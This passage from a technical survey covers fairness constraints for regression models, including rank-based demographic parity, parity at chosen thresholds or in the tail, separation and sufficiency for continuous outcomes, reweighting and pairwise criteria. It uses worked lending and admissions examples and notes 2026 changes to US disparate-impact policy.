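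If the distance only has to shrink from W₂ to ε, the added error is π₀π₁(W₂ − ε)². Closing half the distance therefore adds a quarter as much error as closing all of it, and the same is true of the mean gap. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where removing the last part of the gap added the most error.

They also predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 Californian adults from the 2018 American Community Survey. The model's nine features included education, occupation and sex but not race, which was used only to define the groups and adjust the predictions. The average gap in predictions between White and non-White adults at the same rank was 0.187 on the logarithmic scale, or about 20% of income. Adjusting for exact parity removed more than 90% of the gap on new data and lowered the share of variance that the model explained from 58.2% to 57.4%. Allowing about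 half the original gap to remain recovered 61% of that loss. Under the formula, the recovery would be closer to three quarters, but reading predictions off estimated ranks also reduces accuracy somewhat.

With White, Black and Asian adults as separate groups, the widest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance, although about three quarters of the sample were White. A method that only compared each group with White adults would have missed this gap. Adjusting for exact parity reduced the widest gap on new data from 0.279 to 0.082, which is still about 8% of income, and lowered the share of variance explained by one percentage point. Accuracy may fall more on other tasks, because the loss depends on how large the gaps are compared with the variation in the outcome.

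### Who bears the loss of accuracy

Any method that gives every group the same distribution of predictions loses accuracy when outcomes differ between groups. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proves that if Ŷ is independent of A, the two groups' average absolute errors add up to at least the difference between their average outcomes. If one group's average salary is 20,000 dollars higher, the errors must sum to at least 20,000 dollars. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two groups' outcomes is at most the sum of each group's distance from the shared predictions. Each of those distances is at most that group's error.

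Independence can increase the squared error by more than Zhao's bound. The lender's groups have identical outcomes, so the bound is zero, yet independence adds 6.25 to the squared error. This increase arises because the features carry more information about group 1.

Small groups can lose the most accuracy. With a gap of 20 at every rank and a minority of 10%, the rank rule moves the minority's predictions by 18 and the majority's by 2. This adds 324 to the minority's squared error and 4 to the majority's, but only 36 on average across everyone. In Wang and colleagues' simulation with three groups, the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's. Developers should therefore report the error for each group.

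Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping. Chzhen and colleagues describe Ŷ as the current market salary, which may reflect discrimination. If employers have underpaid women, a rule that pays them more will look inaccurate against past salaries. But the rule would give the same result if past salaries were fair, so this argument depends on evidence about those salaries that is not in the predictions.

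### Equal scores, different treatment

Two applicants with the same prediction of 60 receive 65 and 57.5 because they belong to different groups, which many people would call unequal treatment. Chzhen and colleagues offer a different standard of equality, under which people with the same rank in their own groups should receive the same salary. The rule never reverses the order of two people in the same group.

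Whether ranks are the right basis for comparison depends on why the distributions differ. The lender's two groups repay equally well, so equal approval rates match the shares of reliable borrowers. But the rule doesn't identify which members of group 0 are reliable. At a cutoff of 60 after the adjustment, approved applicants have an average true outcome of 59 in group 0 and 68 in group 1. The lender therefore takes on more risk in group 0, and some of the group's newly approved borrowers may get loans they cannot repay.

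If another variable legitimately explains part of the difference between groups, a developer can rank each person only against people with the same value of that variable. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) takes this approach, using a separate barycentre for each value. The predictions may then still depend on A through that variable.

### Predicting without the protected attribute

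The rank rule uses each person's group to make a prediction. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, point out that the law may forbid using the attribute, or the developer may not have it for new people. Zhao cites the GDPR's restrictions on decisions based on data such as race or religious belief. Training still requires A, since nobody can measure the gap between groups without it.

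A fair rule without A can never be more accurate than the best fair rule with it, because a developer who may use A can also ignore it. In the lender example, suppose a rule based only on X must never give someone a lower prediction than a person with a lower X. Independence then requires every cutoff the rule uses to select the same share of both groups. Only a cutoff at X = 0 does, so the rule can have at most two values. The best such rule predicts 56 for everyone with a positive X and 44 for everyone else. Its average squared error is 120.4, compared with 100 for the rank rule and 156.25 for predicting 50 for everyone.

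Divol and Gaucher prove that, for two groups, the most accurate fair rule without A depends on two numbers. One is the best ordinary prediction from the features, and the other is proportional to

P(A = 1 | X)/π₁ − P(A = 0 | X)/π₀,

which measures how strongly the person's features point to one group or the other. The rule thus replaces the missing attribute with an estimate of it. Two applicants with the same expected outcome can receive different predictions because one of them has features that are typical of group 1, even if those features have nothing to do with repayment. Divol and Gaucher describe this as an indirect form of the unequal treatment that the ban on A should prevent. They also prove that the rule generally does not preserve the order of people's ordinary predictions.

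A person can therefore be ranked lower for resembling a group they do not belong to. When the law permits it, adjusting with A openly avoids this problem and loses less accuracy.

When it does not, a developer can use the method of Agarwal and colleagues, which needs A only in training as long as A is not among the features. A newer option comes from Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*. It adjusts an existing model using estimates of the ordinary prediction and of each person's group probabilities:

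1. Fix a grid of possible predictions.
2. For each person, score every grid value by its squared distance from the ordinary prediction, and add a correction that depends on the person's group probabilities.
3. Pick a grid value at random, with better-scoring values far more likely.

The algorithm learns the corrections from people's features alone, one person at a time, so it can keep running as new applicants arrive. The random choice adds at most log(M)/β to the squared error, where M is the number of grid values and β controls how strongly the choice favours the best scores. With 41 values and β = 10, that is at most 0.37. The fairness guarantee depends on accurate group probabilities, so a model that estimates these probabilities poorly can leave a gap between groups that the developer cannot detect without collecting A.

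## Matching only the quantiles, thresholds or tails that decide outcomes

Independence requires the groups' predictions to have the same distribution everywhere, including at values that never affect a decision. A developer who knows how people will use the predictions can often impose a weaker requirement and lose less accuracy.

| Use of the prediction | What the groups must have in common | Example |
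|---|---|---|
| Somebody adds up the predictions before they affect anyone | The average | A government funds each clinic by its patients' total predicted costs |
| One known cutoff decides | The share above the cutoff | A lender approves everyone above 60 |
| Regulators compare a few summary figures | The shares at a few thresholds, or the predictions at a few ranks | Employers report median pay |
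| Only the highest or lowest predictions lead to action, and their size matters | The distribution beyond a threshold | A hospital monitors its high-risk patients, the riskiest most closely |
| Users choose cutoffs within a known range | The distribution function throughout the range | Lenders set cutoffs between 55 and 65 |
| Nobody knows the later uses | The whole distribution | An agency sells a score to lenders, landlords and insurers |

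A salary or premium that equals the prediction belongs in the last row, because every value affects somebody. Wang and colleagues' tolerances limit the overall distance between groups, whereas the methods below allow no gap in a few places and a much larger gap elsewhere.

### Rules that look at part of the distribution

The 80% rule in US employment law, also called the four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, as Agarwal and colleagues note. It compares selection rates only at the cutoff in use. Suppose an employer interviews everyone whose prediction is above a cutoff, and the predictions follow the lender's two distributions, N(50, 5²) and N(50, 10²). A cutoff of 60 selects 2.3% of group 0 and 15.9% of group 1, a ratio of 14%, which fails the rule. A cutoff of 40 selects 97.7% and 84.1%, a ratio of 86%, which passes, although the employer rejects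 seven times as large a share of group 1 as of group 0.

The EU Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 and the British gender pay gap regulations of 2017 both require employers to report median and quartile statistics, as Charpentier and colleagues note. EU member states had until June 2026 to write the directive into national law. The quartile figures give the shares of women and men in each quarter of the pay scale, and they can reveal a gap that the median doesn't show. If salaries in thousands followed the lender's distributions, both groups would have a median of 50, but group 1 would hold 64% of the salaries in the top quarter, which would start at 54.6, and 64% of those in the lowest quarter.

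A practice has a disparate impact when it harms one group more than another without proven intent. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone, as Knappenberger reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026). In the office's view, the law forbids only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

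The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. In its agenda, the agency projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but it had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. The agency sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

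Rescinding the guidelines would leave Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in force. The EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that its power to issue binding regulations under Title VII covers only procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's disparate impact provisions still protect workers when employers use AI to screen them. A gap in selection rates can therefore still matter in court.

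The Justice Department also objects in its opinion that the guidelines "pressure employers to engage in race-based decision-making". This objection matters for the two methods below because both use each person's group to make the prediction.

### Parity at chosen thresholds

Charpentier and colleagues require parity only at thresholds z₁ < … < z_M that the developer chooses. With target shares ℓ₁ < … < ℓ_M, every group a must satisfy

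P(Ŷ ≤ z_m | A = a) = ℓ_m for each m.

If predictions vary continuously, matching the share of each group at or below a threshold also matches the corresponding quantile. For example, if 91% of each group is at or below 60, then 60 is the 91st percentile of each group. Fixing both the threshold and the share is suitable when a policy sets how many people to select.

A second version sets only the thresholds in advance. At each threshold, every group must have the same share of predictions at or below it as the whole population, and the optimisation determines that share. A third version requires the groups' distribution functions to be equal throughout a range and sets the shares at its two ends in advance.

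Matching two groups' distributions at a few thresholds also limits the gap between them everywhere else. Between two neighbouring thresholds, both groups' distribution functions must lie between the two target shares, so they differ by at most the difference between those shares. Parity at the three quartiles therefore keeps the KS distance at or below 0.25, and parity at the nine deciles keeps it at or below 0.10.

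To find the most accurate rule, Charpentier and colleagues restrict predictions to a grid of K values. For a person in group a with ordinary prediction Ŷ, the rule picks the grid value y that minimises

πₐ(y − Ŷ)² + Σ λₐ,ₘ × [y ≤ z_m],

where πₐ is the group's population share and the bracket equals 1 if y is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps y close to the ordinary prediction. The second adds a charge λ for each threshold that y does not exceed, and a negative charge acts as a credit.

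In the lender's example with a cutoff of 60, the second version sets a charge of 5.6 for group 0 and a credit of 5.6 for group 1. Moving a group 0 applicant from 58 to the cutoff carries a penalty of 0.5 × 2² = 2. Because this is below the charge, the rule raises the prediction to just above 60. The penalty for moving an applicant from 55 would be 12.5, so that prediction stays at 55. The rule raises group 0 predictions between 56.7 and 60 and lowers group 1 predictions between 60 and 63.3. The lender then approves 9.1% of each group. Fewer than 7% of predictions change, and the average squared error rises by only 0.27, compared with 6.25 under full independence.

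The developer estimates the charges in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary regression model on people with known outcomes.
2. Break any ties with tiny random numbers, as for the rank rule.
3. Take a second sample of people with known features and groups but unknown outcomes, and find the charges that bring each group's shares to their targets. This is a convex problem.
4. Apply the formula above to each new person.

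The second sample does not need outcomes because the constraint concerns only the predictions. If N people are in that sample, the expected error in the worst-matched share is at most

C × (1/√N + K²/N),

where C depends on the groups. The bound holds however poor the original model is. The second part comes from ties, and it grows with the number of grid values. A coarse grid costs accuracy instead, because the loss from rounding shrinks in proportion to 1/K. Charpentier and colleagues suggest setting K to about the cube root of N, which is 10 values for 1,000 people.

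The paper's experiments use a grid of 201 values. For the crime data, they calibrate on a fifth of the communities, about 400, so K²/N is about 100. Unless C is tiny, the bound then exceeds 1, the largest possible error in a share, and so guarantees nothing. Support for the method at this grid size therefore comes from the experiments. With about 200 communities per group, a share near one half has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points from chance alone.

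Charpentier and colleagues ran 30 simulations of 4,000 people each, using the synthetic data described in the second section. They fitted a decision tree and imposed parity at three thresholds, with target shares of 25%, 50% and 75%. Under their formula, the median ordinary prediction is 60 in the lower group and about 86 in the higher one. Setting the thresholds at the lower group's quartiles leaves that group almost unchanged but lowers the higher group's median by 26 points. Setting them at the quartiles of the pooled predictions divides the adjustment between the groups. The target shares are the same in both cases, so the choice of thresholds determines which group's predictions move.

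In both the simulations and the crime data, enforcing parity at a few thresholds narrowed the gaps at those thresholds and usually changed the predictions less than matching the whole distributions did. In the simulations, adding thresholds reduced the KS distance and increased the error. This is expected in theory, because with unlimited data, loosening the constraint can never reduce accuracy. The reported error is the distance from the unconstrained model's predictions, so it measures how much the constraint changes the predictions, not how much worse the model predicts outcomes.

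### Parity in the tail

Equal approval rates may not be enough if predictions above the cutoff also determine the size of the loan, because one group's approved members could still have higher predictions than the other's. Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, therefore require the groups' distribution functions to agree at every value from a threshold α upwards, with a share p of each group's predictions at or below α. Their examples are a hospital that picks high-risk patients for intensive monitoring and an authority that ranks applicants for subsidised housing. A developer concerned about the lowest predictions can apply the same condition to −Ŷ.

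The most accurate rule depends on a person's rank u within their own group:

- If u is at most p, the person keeps their ordinary prediction, or receives α if the prediction is higher than α.
- If u is above p, the person receives the weighted average of all groups' predictions at that rank, or a value just above α if that average is lower.

The rank rule from the previous section applies only to the top of each group. In the lender's example with α = 60 and p = 0.909, the top 9.1% of each group receive predictions with the same distribution, the upper end of N(50, 7.5²). Group 1 applicants with ordinary predictions between 60 and 63.3 receive 60, and everyone else keeps their ordinary prediction. The average squared error rises by 2.05.

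Sometimes no rule is exactly optimal. Suppose the lender wants 20% of each group to have predictions above 60. The average of the two groups' 80th-percentile predictions is only 56.3, so the rule has to raise some people's predictions to just above 60. Any value above 60 could be slightly closer to it, so there is no best one. Le Nhat and colleagues solve this by adding a small number, 0.00001 in their experiments, to the threshold.

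They also describe a version that chooses p to minimise the error. In the lender example, this puts only 6.1% of each group above 60 instead of 9.1%, which reduces the added error from 2.05 to 1.95 but approves a third fewer people. The error falls because, for applicants near the cutoff, lowering one group 1 prediction to 60 adds less error than moving both groups' predictions to a common value. If the number of approvals matters, the developer should fix p in advance.

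Le Nhat and colleagues estimate ranks and quantiles from people with unknown outcomes, using the same split samples as the rank rule. For any original model, the expected gap above the threshold shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smallest group's sample size. The method uses no grid, so there is no additional term from one. Estimates for small groups can still be imprecise. In their law school data, 1,701 of 22,342 students are non-white, and about 400 of these are in the calibration sample. If 200 of them are used to estimate the ranks, a share near 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

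Le Nhat and colleagues first tested the rule on simulated data in which

Y = 3(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + A) + noise,

where the features are independent and standard normal, and A is 1 if X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. They set α = 0 and p = 0.5. About 30% of group 0 and 88% of group 1 have ordinary predictions above 0, so the rule must raise a fifth of group 0 above the threshold. It also gives 38% of group 1 a prediction of exactly 0. The two distribution functions coincided above the threshold afterwards, but the predictions no longer distinguish between the people in that 38%.

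They also trained random forests on law school grades, the crime data and California house prices, with northern and southern areas as the two groups for house prices. Over 20 random splits of each data set, lowering α gradually moved the results from those of the unconstrained model to those of full parity, increasing the prediction error and reducing the KS distance. A developer can therefore use α to choose how much of the distribution to equalise, but these results do not show which value is appropriate.

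### When the cutoff moves

A model can treat two groups equally at one cutoff and very differently at the next. The table compares the constraints on the lender's predictions. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for group 0. The fourth row uses the third version of threshold parity, with the shares at both ends of the range chosen to minimise the error.

| Constraint | Share above 60 | Share above 61 | Share at or below 40 | Added squared error |
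|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3%, 15.9% | 1.4%, 13.6% | 2.3%, 15.9% | 0 |
| Parity at 60 only | 9.1% in both | 1.4%, 9.1% | 2.3%, 15.9% | 0.27 |
| Parity from 60 upwards | 9.1% in both | 7.1% in both | 2.3%, 15.9% | 2.05 |
| Parity from 55 to 65 | 9.1% in both | 7.1% in both | 2.3%, 15.9% | 2.14 |
| Full independence | 9.1% in both | 7.1% in both | 9.1% in both | 6.25 |

If the lender raises its cutoff from 60 to 61, parity disappears. The group 0 applicants whose predictions the rule raised are only just above 60, so they all fail. Every group 1 applicant above 60 had a prediction of at least 63.3 and still passes. Group 1's approval rate is then more than six times group 0's. The adjustment also leaves the KS distance between the groups unchanged at 0.16. Parity at every cutoff from 60 upwards protects against stricter cutoffs but not looser ones. At a cutoff of 58, the lender would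 approve 9.1% of group 0 and 21.2% of group 1.

A developer can also choose thresholds that hide a disparity. In each of the lender's groups, exactly half the people have predictions above 50, so a developer could promise parity at 50 and meet that promise without changing any prediction. Charpentier and colleagues warn that poorly chosen thresholds can conceal disparities elsewhere or serve as superficial compliance. They recommend publishing the thresholds, testing alternatives, checking errors and subgroups, and monitoring the model after deployment. They also note that moving people across a cutoff can create unexpected incentives when small differences in the score matter.

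The main argument for local constraints is that full independence changes predictions that don't affect decisions. Under the rank rule, a prediction of 45 becomes 42.5 in group 0 and 46.3 in group 1, but a lender with a cutoff of 60 refuses both applicants with or without the change. Full independence adds 6.25 to the squared error, and 4.3 of that comes from people outside the top 9.1% of their group, most of whom the lender would have refused anyway.

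This argument depends on the lower predictions having no other use. A hospital that builds a model for its own wards can check this, but a credit agency that sells the same score to many lenders cannot. Some lenders may use the lower scores to set interest rates or exclude the worst risks. If the developer can hold users to a range of cutoffs, for example by contract, parity throughout that range is a reasonable compromise. For cutoffs between 55 and 65, parity adds about a third as much error as full independence. However, a lender who ignores the contract and sets a cutoff of 40 would still reject seven times as large a share of group 1.

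## Separation and sufficiency when outcomes are continuous

Independence ignores the true outcome Y, but separation and sufficiency take it into account. Separation compares groups' predictions among people with the same outcome, and sufficiency compares groups' outcomes among people with the same prediction. Developers often replace these criteria with conditions on averages or correlations, which can hold even when separation or sufficiency fails, just as predictions can be uncorrelated with a protected attribute and still depend on it.

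Suppose a university scores applicants with a test, and the score equals their later grade plus noise. Grades follow N(0, 1) in two equal-sized groups, but the noise is normal with mean 0 and a variance of 1 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. Students with the same grade then have the same average score in both groups. But among students with a grade of 0, 2.3% of group 0 and 12.4% of group 1 score above 2. A check that compares average scores at each grade would miss this difference.

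### Partial correlation

The partial correlation between prediction and attribute, given the outcome, is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each the part that a straight line in Y explains. It is zero when

corr(Ŷ, A) = corr(A, Y) × corr(Y, Ŷ).

This is the correlation version of separation. For sufficiency, Y and Ŷ swap places, and the condition becomes

corr(A, Y) = corr(A, Ŷ) × corr(Y, Ŷ).

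The university's test satisfies the first equation, because A is uncorrelated with both the score and the grade.

The second equation is Darlington's version of Cleary's (1966) criterion in *Test Bias*, which is based on consistent errors of prediction. Darlington also derived the first equation, and reduced a rival criterion by Robert Thorndike to corr(A, Ŷ) = corr(A, Y). Hutchinson and Mitchell reproduce his comparison for a correlation of 0.2 between attribute and outcome. If the test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, its correlation with the attribute must be 0.4 under Cleary's criterion, 0.2 under Thorndike's and 0.1 under the correlation version of separation. As the test becomes less accurate, the required correlation with the attribute rises under Cleary's criterion and falls under separation. If the test's correlation with the outcome is below 0.2, Cleary's criterion requires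 a correlation above 1, so no test can satisfy it. Thorndike's value is the geometric mean of the other two, but Darlington warned that a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

If Ŷ, Y and A are jointly normal, these equations are equivalent to separation and sufficiency, just as zero correlation is then equivalent to independence. The equivalence also holds for an attribute with two values if Y and Ŷ are jointly normal within each group and have the same variances and covariance in both. The university's scores do not meet this condition because their noise differs between the groups.

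Hutchinson and Mitchell also warn that conditional independence does not guarantee zero partial correlation. Let Y be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let Ŷ = Y², and let A be 1 when Y is more than 0.5 away from zero. Separation holds because Y alone determines the prediction. But neither Ŷ nor A is linearly correlated with Y, so removing the linear effect of Y leaves their correlation unchanged, and the partial correlation between Ŷ and A given Y is 0.84. A penalty on partial correlation would push the developer away from this model even though it satisfies separation.

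### One example, three scores

Now suppose the average outcome μ is 0.5 in group 1 and −0.5 in group 0. Within each group, Y follows N(μ, 1), and the developer observes X = Y + noise, where the noise follows N(0, 1) in both groups. The table compares three scores, with each gap measured as group 1 minus group 0.

| Score | Gap in average score | Gap in average score at the same outcome | Gap in average outcome at the same score | Criterion met |
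|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Separation |
| 0.5X + 0.5μ | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Sufficiency |
| X − μ | 0 | −1 | 1 | Independence |

The spreads are equal across the groups in this example, so a gap of zero means that the whole distributions match.

X satisfies separation because the noise does not depend on the group. But X does not satisfy sufficiency, since the average outcome when X = 1 is 0.75 in group 1 and 0.25 in group 0. High outcomes are rarer in group 0, so a high score there is more often due to noise.

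The second score, 0.5X + 0.5μ, corrects for this. It is the average outcome among people with the same X in the same group, so it is the most accurate prediction from X and group. People with the same score have the same distribution of outcomes in both groups. However, people with an outcome of 0 receive an average score of 0.25 in one group and −0.25 in the other.

The score X − μ measures how far a person's X is from their group's mean, so it follows N(0, 2) in both groups. But someone in group 1 scores 1 point lower on average than someone in group 0 with the same outcome.

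Rescaling a score changes its error but does not affect any of the three criteria. After rescaling, the average squared error is 0.50 for the second score, 0.56 for X and 0.75 for X − μ. X + 0.41μ satisfies the correlation form of Thorndike's criterion but meets none of the three.

### Why the criteria conflict

Conditional mutual information, I(Ŷ; A | Y), measures how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the group for someone who already knows the outcome. It is zero exactly under separation, and I(Y; A | Ŷ) is zero exactly under sufficiency. Someone who learns both the prediction and the outcome gains the same total information about A in either order:

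I(Ŷ; A) + I(Y; A | Ŷ) = I(Y; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y).

| Score | I(Ŷ; A), zero under independence | I(Y; A \| Ŷ), zero under sufficiency | I(Y; A) | I(Ŷ; A \| Y), zero under separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.5X + 0.5μ | 0.201 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.090 |
| X − μ | 0 | 0.201 | 0.111 | 0.090 |

The developer cannot change I(Y; A), which is 0.111 nats here. The two terms on the left must add up to at least that much, so independence and sufficiency cannot both hold when outcomes differ between groups.

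Separation and sufficiency cannot both hold if outcomes differ between the groups and every outcome can occur with every prediction. Given someone's outcome and prediction, the probability that they belong to group 1 depends only on the outcome under separation and only on the prediction under sufficiency. When both hold under this condition, the probability must be constant, so outcomes have the same distribution in both groups. A perfect prediction avoids the conflict because each outcome occurs with only one prediction.

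Independence and separation can hold together in unusual cases. In this example, the distance of Y from zero has the same distribution in both groups, so a score equal to that distance plus noise satisfies both criteria. But this score cannot distinguish high outcomes from low ones.

Steinberg and colleagues observed the conflict between separation and sufficiency in the Communities and Crime data. A linear model without a fairness penalty almost satisfied sufficiency. As they increased the weight on Berk and colleagues' group penalty, the model came closer to separation, but among communities with the same predicted crime rate, the distribution of actual crime depended more on race.

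### Errors that average zero

Cleary's criterion concerns only average errors, so it does not guarantee sufficiency. In the university example, the best prediction is X/2 in group 0 and X/4 in group 1, because the test is noisier for group 1 and its scores should get less weight. Among students with the same prediction, the average grade equals that prediction in both groups. The partial correlation between grade and group, given the prediction, is therefore zero.

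But the grades vary around the prediction with a variance of 0.5 in group 0 and 0.75 in group 1. Of the students with a prediction of 1, 7.9% of group 0 and 12.4% of group 1 end up with a grade below 0. Knowing a student's group would improve an estimate of that risk, so the prediction does not satisfy sufficiency.

The university could satisfy sufficiency by adding random noise with a variance of 2 to group 0's scores. Both groups' error variances would then be 0.75, but the average squared error would rise from 0.625 to 0.75, and group 1's predictions would not improve. A more informative test for group 1 would remove the difference without increasing the error.

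### Estimating dependence when outcomes do not repeat

With yes/no outcomes, an analyst can check separation by comparing the groups' predictions among people with the same outcome. When Y is continuous, each value occurs about once, so there is nobody to compare. Steinberg and colleagues instead train two classifiers. One guesses the group from the outcome and the prediction, and the other from the outcome alone. Their average log ratio estimates I(Ŷ; A | Y):

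(1/n) × Σ log(ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ, ŷᵢ) / ρ(aᵢ | yᵢ)).

For sufficiency, the second classifier takes the prediction as input instead of the outcome. A training penalty for separation needs only the first classifier, because the second then uses the outcome and does not depend on the regression model.

In the simulations in their companion paper, the estimated violations followed the order that theory predicts. When the groups' predictions differed only in how much noise they contained, the estimate was 32% of its maximum for separation, 26% for sufficiency and 8% for independence. When the groups' average outcomes differed but their predictions did not, it was 84% for separation, 90% for sufficiency and about zero for independence.

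The choice of classifier matters here, as it did for independence. A linear classifier gives the prediction no weight whenever the partial correlation is zero, so it would miss the university's unequal noise. It would detect it if squares and products of Y and Ŷ were added as inputs. The sufficiency penalty remains largely untested on real data, because the unpenalised linear models in Steinberg and colleagues' experiments already satisfied sufficiency.

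Sorting outcomes and predictions into classes and counting people can still overestimate the separation violation. The overestimate Xu derived, shown earlier for independence, is multiplied by the number of outcome classes. With 20 classes of each kind, two groups and 1,000 people, it is 0.19 nats, about twice the true separation violation of 0.5X + 0.5μ. With five classes of each kind it falls to 0.01 nats, but people in the same wide class can have different outcomes. If group 1 has the higher ones, its higher predictions look like a violation even when separation holds.

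### Reweighting the training data

FairReweighing, which Xi and Yu published in November 2025, aims for separation by changing how much each person counts in training. The weight of a person in group a with outcome y is

P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y).

The method estimates the densities by counting neighbours within a fixed radius or by smoothing with a Gaussian kernel, so it works even when every outcome value is unique. Any model that accepts weights can then use them, and there is no penalty coefficient to tune.

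In the three-score example, an outcome of 1 is 2.7 times as common in group 1 as in group 0. People with that outcome receive a weight of 0.68 in group 1 and 1.86 in group 0. The weights make group and outcome unrelated, so a weighted regression on X and A gives A a coefficient of zero. Its predictions, about 0.56X, satisfy separation. People in group 0 with an outcome of 3 receive a weight of 10.5, so a few of them can strongly influence the model.

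Xi and Yu prove that the method gives separation on the training data if the features are independent of A among people with the same outcome. The university's test violates this assumption because its noise depends on the group. The grades have the same distribution in both groups, so every weight equals 1 and the method leaves the violation unchanged.

They tested the method with linear regression on 20 random splits of each data set. The table shows the estimated separation violation in nats, followed by the average squared error.

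| Method | Law school grades, by race | Crime, by racial percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.056, error 0.073 | 0.205, error 0.020 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.023, error 0.075 | 0.055, error 0.024 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.024, error 0.075 | 0.048, error 0.024 |
| FairReweighing, neighbours | 0.014, error 0.074 | 0.011, error 0.024 |
| FairReweighing, kernel | 0.017, error 0.079 | 0.013, error 0.025 |

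FairReweighing reduced the violation most in both cases, with a similar loss of accuracy. However, the estimates in the last column come from Xi and Yu's linear regressions for continuous attributes, so they depend only on the partial correlation. The neighbour version reduced the estimated violation from about 0.58 to 0.15, but this measure cannot detect other kinds of dependence that may have remained.

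### The price of separation

A developer may accept some violation of separation in return for accuracy. Xu (February 2026) describes the best available trade-offs as a frontier, measuring accuracy by I(Ŷ; Y) and the violation by I(Ŷ; A | Y). If the developer may choose between models at random for each person and record the choice, the frontier is concave, so each further reduction of the same size in the violation lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

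In the three-score example, 0.5X + 0.5μ has an accuracy of 0.458 nats and a violation of 0.090, while X has an accuracy of 0.405 nats and no violation. Using each score for half of the people halves the violation and loses half of the 0.053-nat difference in accuracy. The frontier is at least as good as this mixture, so halving the violation lowers accuracy by at most 0.026 nats.

Xu also proves that the loss is unavoidable when the features are independent of A among people with the same outcome and no range of outcomes is exclusive to one group. Under these conditions, every prediction that satisfies separation has a counterpart that ignores A and has the same joint distribution with Y. The two are equally accurate by any measure that compares predictions with outcomes, including squared error. In the example, separation therefore raises the squared error from 0.50 to about 0.56, the lowest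 possible using X alone.

These results cover continuous outcomes, but Xu's training method counts people in each outcome class. A regression developer can therefore rely on the theory but needs another way to estimate the violation. All the experiments involve classification. On a bank's marketing data, accuracy barely fell until the violation was close to zero, then fell steeply.

### Comparing pairs of people

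*Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression* (Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues, 2020) compares people whose outcomes differ, which avoids having to match people on outcomes. It takes pairs with one person from each group and measures how often the person with the higher outcome receives the higher prediction. Pairwise equal opportunity requires this share to be the same whichever group the person with the higher outcome belongs to. The 1,994 communities in the crime data form almost two million pairs, so there are plenty of comparisons. For a numerical attribute such as age, the method compares pairs in which the older person has the higher outcome with pairs in which the younger one does.

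This criterion is not equivalent to separation, as the three-score example shows. The table gives the share of pairs that each score orders correctly.

| Score | Group 1 member has the higher outcome | Group 0 member has the higher outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X | 81% | 70% |
| 0.5X + 0.5μ | 93% | 45% |
| X − μ | 62% | 88% |
| X − 0.3μ | 76% | 76% |

X satisfies separation but fails the pairwise criterion. The two outcomes differ by 1.58 on average when the group 1 member has the higher outcome, and by 0.83 when the group 0 member does, so pairs of the first kind are easier to order. Meeting the pairwise criterion here requires subtracting 0.3μ, which lowers the scores of group 1 members relative to group 0 members with the same outcomes.

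The criterion can also hold when separation fails. In the university example, the grades and scores are symmetric about zero in both groups, so the two shares are equal even though the noise differs.

Narasimhan and colleagues train a model while limiting the difference between the two shares to 0.01. Their algorithm adjusts the model and raises the weight on whichever constraint the model violates. For law students' grades, with gender as the attribute, the difference on test data fell from 0.30 to 0.02, while the average squared error rose only from 0.142 to 0.143. The model still ordered only about 65% of mixed pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. For crime, with the percentage of Black residents as the attribute, the difference fell from 0.33 to 0.03, but the error rose by a third, from 0.021 to 0.028.

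Xi and Yu compared this pairwise method with FairReweighing and found that it reduced the separation violation less. On the law school data, the violation was 0.036 nats with the pairwise method and 0.014 with the neighbour version of FairReweighing. This is not surprising, because the pairwise method was designed for a different criterion.

### Criteria on the errors

Some criteria apply to the error Ŷ − Y instead of the prediction. Grari and colleagues define equalized residuals as independence between the error and the attribute. Their example is car insurance, where young drivers have higher claims. Demographic parity would make older drivers subsidise younger ones, whereas equalized residuals allow higher premiums for the young as long as the errors are similar at every age. Grari and colleagues enforce the criterion by penalising the maximal correlation between error and age.

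Requiring equal error distributions across groups is a different criterion from both separation and sufficiency. In the three-score example, the errors of X follow N(0, 1) in both groups and those of 0.5X + 0.5μ follow N(0, 0.5), so both scores meet this criterion. Rescaling X to 0.56X gives the most accurate prediction that satisfies separation, but this prediction is on average 0.22 too low in group 1 and 0.22 too high in group 0.

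Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare error distributions with the Anderson–Darling test, which is more sensitive to differences in the tails than the KS test. They applied it to weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties during 2021, and it rejected equal error distributions for all five forecasting models. In the combined model, average errors were −10% in counties with a larger non-Hispanic White share than the country as a whole and −6% in the others, with standard deviations of 33% and 36%. Each model had at least 44,000 forecasts, so even small differences could be statistically significant. The forecasts also cover the same counties each week, so they are less informative than the same number of independent observations.

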